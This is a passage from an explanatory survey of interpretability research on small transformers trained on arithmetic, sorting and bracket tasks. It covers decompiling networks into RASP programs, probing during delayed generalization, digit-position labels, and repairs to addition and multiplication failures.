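The failing networks do not appear to contain the better algorithm. Their second layer almost never attends to the number that comes next, and switching that layer off changes nothing. A different start to training would have produced a network that sorts long lists, but the finished networks contain little of that ability for a repair to recover.

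### Turning networks into programs

In these studies, researchers worked out each mechanism largely by hand and risked finding what they were looking for. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer: selecting positions, averaging their contents, and applying a function at each position.

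The method first rewrites the network as a program, with a separate variable for every path through the layers. It then deletes lines that hardly affect the network's predictions and replaces tables of weights with simple operations where it can. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network's full program had 56 lines and a four-layer network's had 16,201,616. Both shrank to the same three lines, which calculate each symbol's share of the string and choose the largest.

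Another program avoids the problem that averages cause for counting. The task was to decide which brackets may come next in a string with brackets nested at most four deep. The string begins with a start marker that occurs only once, so in a string of n tokens its share is 1/n. The program allows another opening bracket if

share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers.

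Multiplying both sides by n gives the correct condition, that fewer than four brackets are open. The program never has to calculate n, so the rule does not depend on the length of the string.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. They counted a program as successful if its predictions matched the network's at every scored position for at least 90% of inputs.

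| Type of task | Tasks learned for longer inputs | Successful programs among these | Tasks not learned for longer inputs | Successful programs among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Artificial languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method reproduces a network's own predictions, right or wrong, so a network with a short false rule should also yield a short program. The right-hand columns show that none of the six failing networks yielded one. This fits a collection of heuristics better than a single false rule, although some false rules may be awkward to write in RASP.

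The method can also miss a rule that the network contains. It requires replacing the network's normalization steps, which rescale the activity in each layer, with simpler ones. This replacement failed for brackets nested up to three deep, although the method found similar programs for maximum depths of two, four and twelve. It seems unlikely that only the depth-three network lacks a rule. The 90% threshold also leaves up to one input in ten unexplained, and those inputs could be the unusual ones that matter most outside the training domain.

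### What probes found during a long delay

A probe is an easier way to look for hidden knowledge, because it doesn't require explaining the whole calculation. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) used probes on networks that learn one step of the Collatz sequence, which is n/2 for an even number and 3n + 1 for an odd one. The networks got their training numbers right within 1,500 training steps. Accuracy on new numbers from the same range then rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps, or stayed low, when the training set was small, but there was no long delay with a larger set.

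The networks needed about 400 training numbers to reach 90% accuracy on new ones in base 6, and about 6,000 in base 8. The difference comes from carries. When a network triples the digit 5 and adds an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2, it gets 15, 16 or 17. In base 6, each of these contains two sixes, so the outgoing carry is always 2. In base 8, the outgoing carry is 1 for 15 but 2 for 16 and 17, so it depends on the incoming carry. A run of such digits lets the last digit of a number affect digits far to its left. When the networks had slightly fewer base-8 training numbers than they needed, their accuracy on odd numbers fell as these runs got longer.

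To find out what a network had learned before it could answer correctly, Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained probes on its encoder, the half that reads the input. The network used base 8 and started to answer new numbers correctly around step 44,000. For comparison, she trained the same probes on the plain input digits and on an encoder with random weights. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent.

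| What the probe read | n modulo 16 | First digit of the answer | Length of the carry chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input digits | 100 | 60.7 | 86.3 |
| Untrained encoder | 100 | 85.2 | 90.4 |
| Encoder at step 2,000 | 100 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| Encoder at step 160,000 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

The probes did nearly as well on an encoder that had learned nothing as on the network at step 2,000. Their scores therefore do not establish that the network had hidden knowledge at that step, when it was still far from answering new numbers reliably. The last two digits of n in base 8 determine n modulo 16, so a probe can read n modulo 16 from any encoder that preserves those digits. A perfect score for n modulo 16 shows only that the encoder has kept information already present in the input.

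Even when training has made a quantity readable, the network may not use it. Experimenters train the probe separately, so it can pick up a pattern that the later parts of the network don't use. Yue and Vance could usually recover the order of two large numbers from an image model's encoding of the prompt, yet the model drew the wrong number of objects. To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change it inside the network and check that the answer changes as the proposed rule predicts. Nanda and colleagues did something close to this when they removed the circles.

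Gomezjurado Gonzalez also ran a stronger test than probing. She froze an encoder that had trained for 500,000 steps on 1,000 numbers, then trained a new decoder (the half of the network that writes the answer) on 1,000 numbers. The pair reached 96% accuracy on new numbers. A new decoder on a frozen random encoder reached 27%, and a whole network trained from scratch reached 37%. The trained encoder therefore contained something useful that the small training set alone did not provide.

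The encoder did not hold this solution from the beginning, however. New decoders reached only 30% and 33% with encoders saved at steps 2,000 and 10,000, but 60% with the encoder from step 50,000 and 93% with the one from step 200,000. If the encoder had held a nearly complete solution before step 44,000, the early versions should have helped much more. The comparison is only suggestive, because it used one network and trained each decoder for only 1,000 steps, but it indicates that grokking need not follow the pattern in modular addition, where the rule formed well before the answers improved.

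### Labels for the columns

A successful repair can also show whether a rule was already present, but only if the repair does not teach the rule. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) suspected that aligning the digits of two numbers is harder for transformers than adding them. They introduced the Abacus labels that Barman and colleagues later tested. Both numbers and the answer start with the units digit, and digits in the same column get the same label.

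During training, the digit labels in each batch of sums started from a random number between 1 and 100. A 20-digit sum could have labels 1 to 20 or 81 to 100, which trained the network on high labels without showing it long numbers. In tests, the labels always started from 1. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, a standard transformer with these labels scored 92.9% on longer sums of up to 100 digits. Feeding the input into later layers again and reusing the same layers raised this to 99.1%. The networks could handle sums of about 120 digits, and the highest label used in training was also about 120.

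A sorting task suggests that the column labels help a network align digits but not keep track of more items. After training on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, a network with Abacus labels correctly sorted 69% of lists with longer numbers, compared with 55% for a network with a different kind of label. On lists with more numbers, the Abacus network sorted 10% correctly and the other network 21%.

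McLeish and colleagues trained every network from scratch, with any digit labels in place from the start. The labels made it easier to learn a rule that works for long numbers, so the experiment is an example of teaching a rule, although it looks like repairing the way a correct rule is applied. It does not show that the networks without labels had learned the same rule and only lacked a way to line up the digits, like a person who can add but misaligns the columns.

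### An addition failure in stages

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) tried to repair failures one at a time. He trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form 49+07=056. Adding one column means combining two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, all of which occur in the training sums. A network that had learned the same rule for every column could therefore add three-digit numbers without further training.

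The basic network got 92.0% of the two-digit sums right, but only 0.1% when the same numbers had an extra zero in front, as in 049+007=0056. Other position labels, including a simplified version of labels for digits, did not fix this. These networks were much smaller than those of McLeish and colleagues and were trained on only one length, so the two results are compatible. Shintani then added training examples for each obstacle. The table compares the results with those of networks trained without these examples. In the last three rows, the comparison networks received an equal amount of other extra data.

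| Obstacle | Targeted examples | What the test counts | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar layout | The same small sums with an extra zero | Small sums in the new layout | 0.1% | 44.3% |
| Hundreds digit copies the carry | Examples for the hundreds column | Upper two digits of three-digit sums | 0.1% | 68.9% |
| Lower digits do not match the upper ones | Lower digits together with correct upper digits | Whole three-digit sums | 31.0% | 54.1% |
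| Tens digit too low or too high | Examples for the tens digit | Whole sums of 1,000 or more | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The rows do not show all four repairs on a single network, and the last row is for a larger design. The middle two rows cover sums with no carry into the hundreds column.

The second obstacle is a false rule that fits the training data perfectly. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 if it does not, so the network can simply output the carry. For 289 + 173, this rule gives a hundreds digit of 1 instead of 4. Shintani found that the network scored the carry much higher than the correct digit. Training on the targeted examples reversed this ranking, but training on the same amount of repeated data did not.

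If the network had learned a general rule for adding columns, repairing the layout should have let it use that rule. But with the repaired layout, it still got every three-digit sum without a carry into the hundreds wrong, and its score on ordinary two-digit sums fell to 58.9%. The success of later repairs also depended on what the extra examples contained. The best explanation is that these networks had learned to add only in particular columns, and that each set of examples taught them more of the rule. Marcus's copying networks had a similar limitation.

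### Multiplication and the running sum

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied a failure inside the training domain. They trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got only about 1% of products right, even among those it had trained on, and a twelve-layer network did no better. But about 81% of the individual digits were right. The network first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and eventually the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between.

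The middle digits depend on many pairs of input digits. Number the digits from the right, starting with 0, and call the digits of the two inputs aᵢ and bⱼ. The running sum for digit k of the answer is

Sₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from the column before.

The digit is Sₖ mod 10, and the new carry is Sₖ/10 rounded down. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

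Bai and colleagues compared the failing network with one that was first trained on problems with written steps. The training program removed a few tokens of those steps after each epoch, until only the question and the answer were left. This second network got every test product right. Its first layer attended to the pairs of digits that had to be multiplied, and its second layer collected the results. Probes could read the running sum from it much more accurately than from the failing network. Changing an input digit also changed the scores of the output digits it should affect, whereas many of these effects were missing in the failing network.

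Bai and colleagues' repair added a penalty during training for errors in predicting Sₖ from the output of two attention heads, and used no written steps. With this penalty, a two-layer network reached 99% accuracy and developed a similar pattern of attention to pairs of digits.

This repair taught the network a new rule. Before the repair, the network could not have been calculating the right sum, because its scores barely responded to some of the digits on which the answer depends. The probe's poor result would be weak evidence by itself, since the network could store the running sum in a form that a simple probe cannot read. The network was already large enough for the correct method, but ordinary training did not produce it.

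The network that learned from written steps also arranges the ten digits in two parallel pentagons, one of even digits and one of odd, so a single direction separates even from odd. An error in position around a pentagon would change the digit but not whether it is even or odd. This could explain why Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits usually had the same parity as the correct ones, although the two studies examined different networks.

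### Changing one part after training

In all three repair studies, training could change the arithmetic as well as the part the researchers meant to fix. To test whether a network already contains the rule, an experimenter should freeze the weights that do the arithmetic after training, change one other part, and test the network without further training. In a test of this kind, He and Wu gave a trained string-reversing network larger counters, and its failures moved to the new limit. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze the encoder but had to train a new decoder, which could have learned part of the rule.

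An experimenter could test the three-digit adder of Xu and colleagues in this way if it were also trained to compare three-digit numbers. The experimenter would freeze all its weights except the label for the thousands place in the input, train that label only on comparisons of four-digit numbers, and check that the network now compares them correctly. The experimenter would then give it 1,349 + 2,705. If it outputs 4,054, it already had a rule for addition that covers the thousands column, because the new label could not have learned addition from comparisons. The fault would then have been in how the network read the numbers.

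A useful control would be to train a second network on a + b + 3 instead of addition, then apply the same repair. If the repair only extends a learned rule to the thousands digit, this network should output 4,057.

Success would be easier to interpret than failure, because a label that works for comparison might not suit addition. Shintani's results suggest that the adder would fail. Two numbers below 1,000 add up to at most 1,998, so the thousands digit of every training answer was the carry from the hundreds column. If the network learned to output that carry, it will still answer 1,054 after the repair, however well it reads the thousands digits. A network that adds every column with the same part and passes the carry along would have a better chance of answering 4,054.
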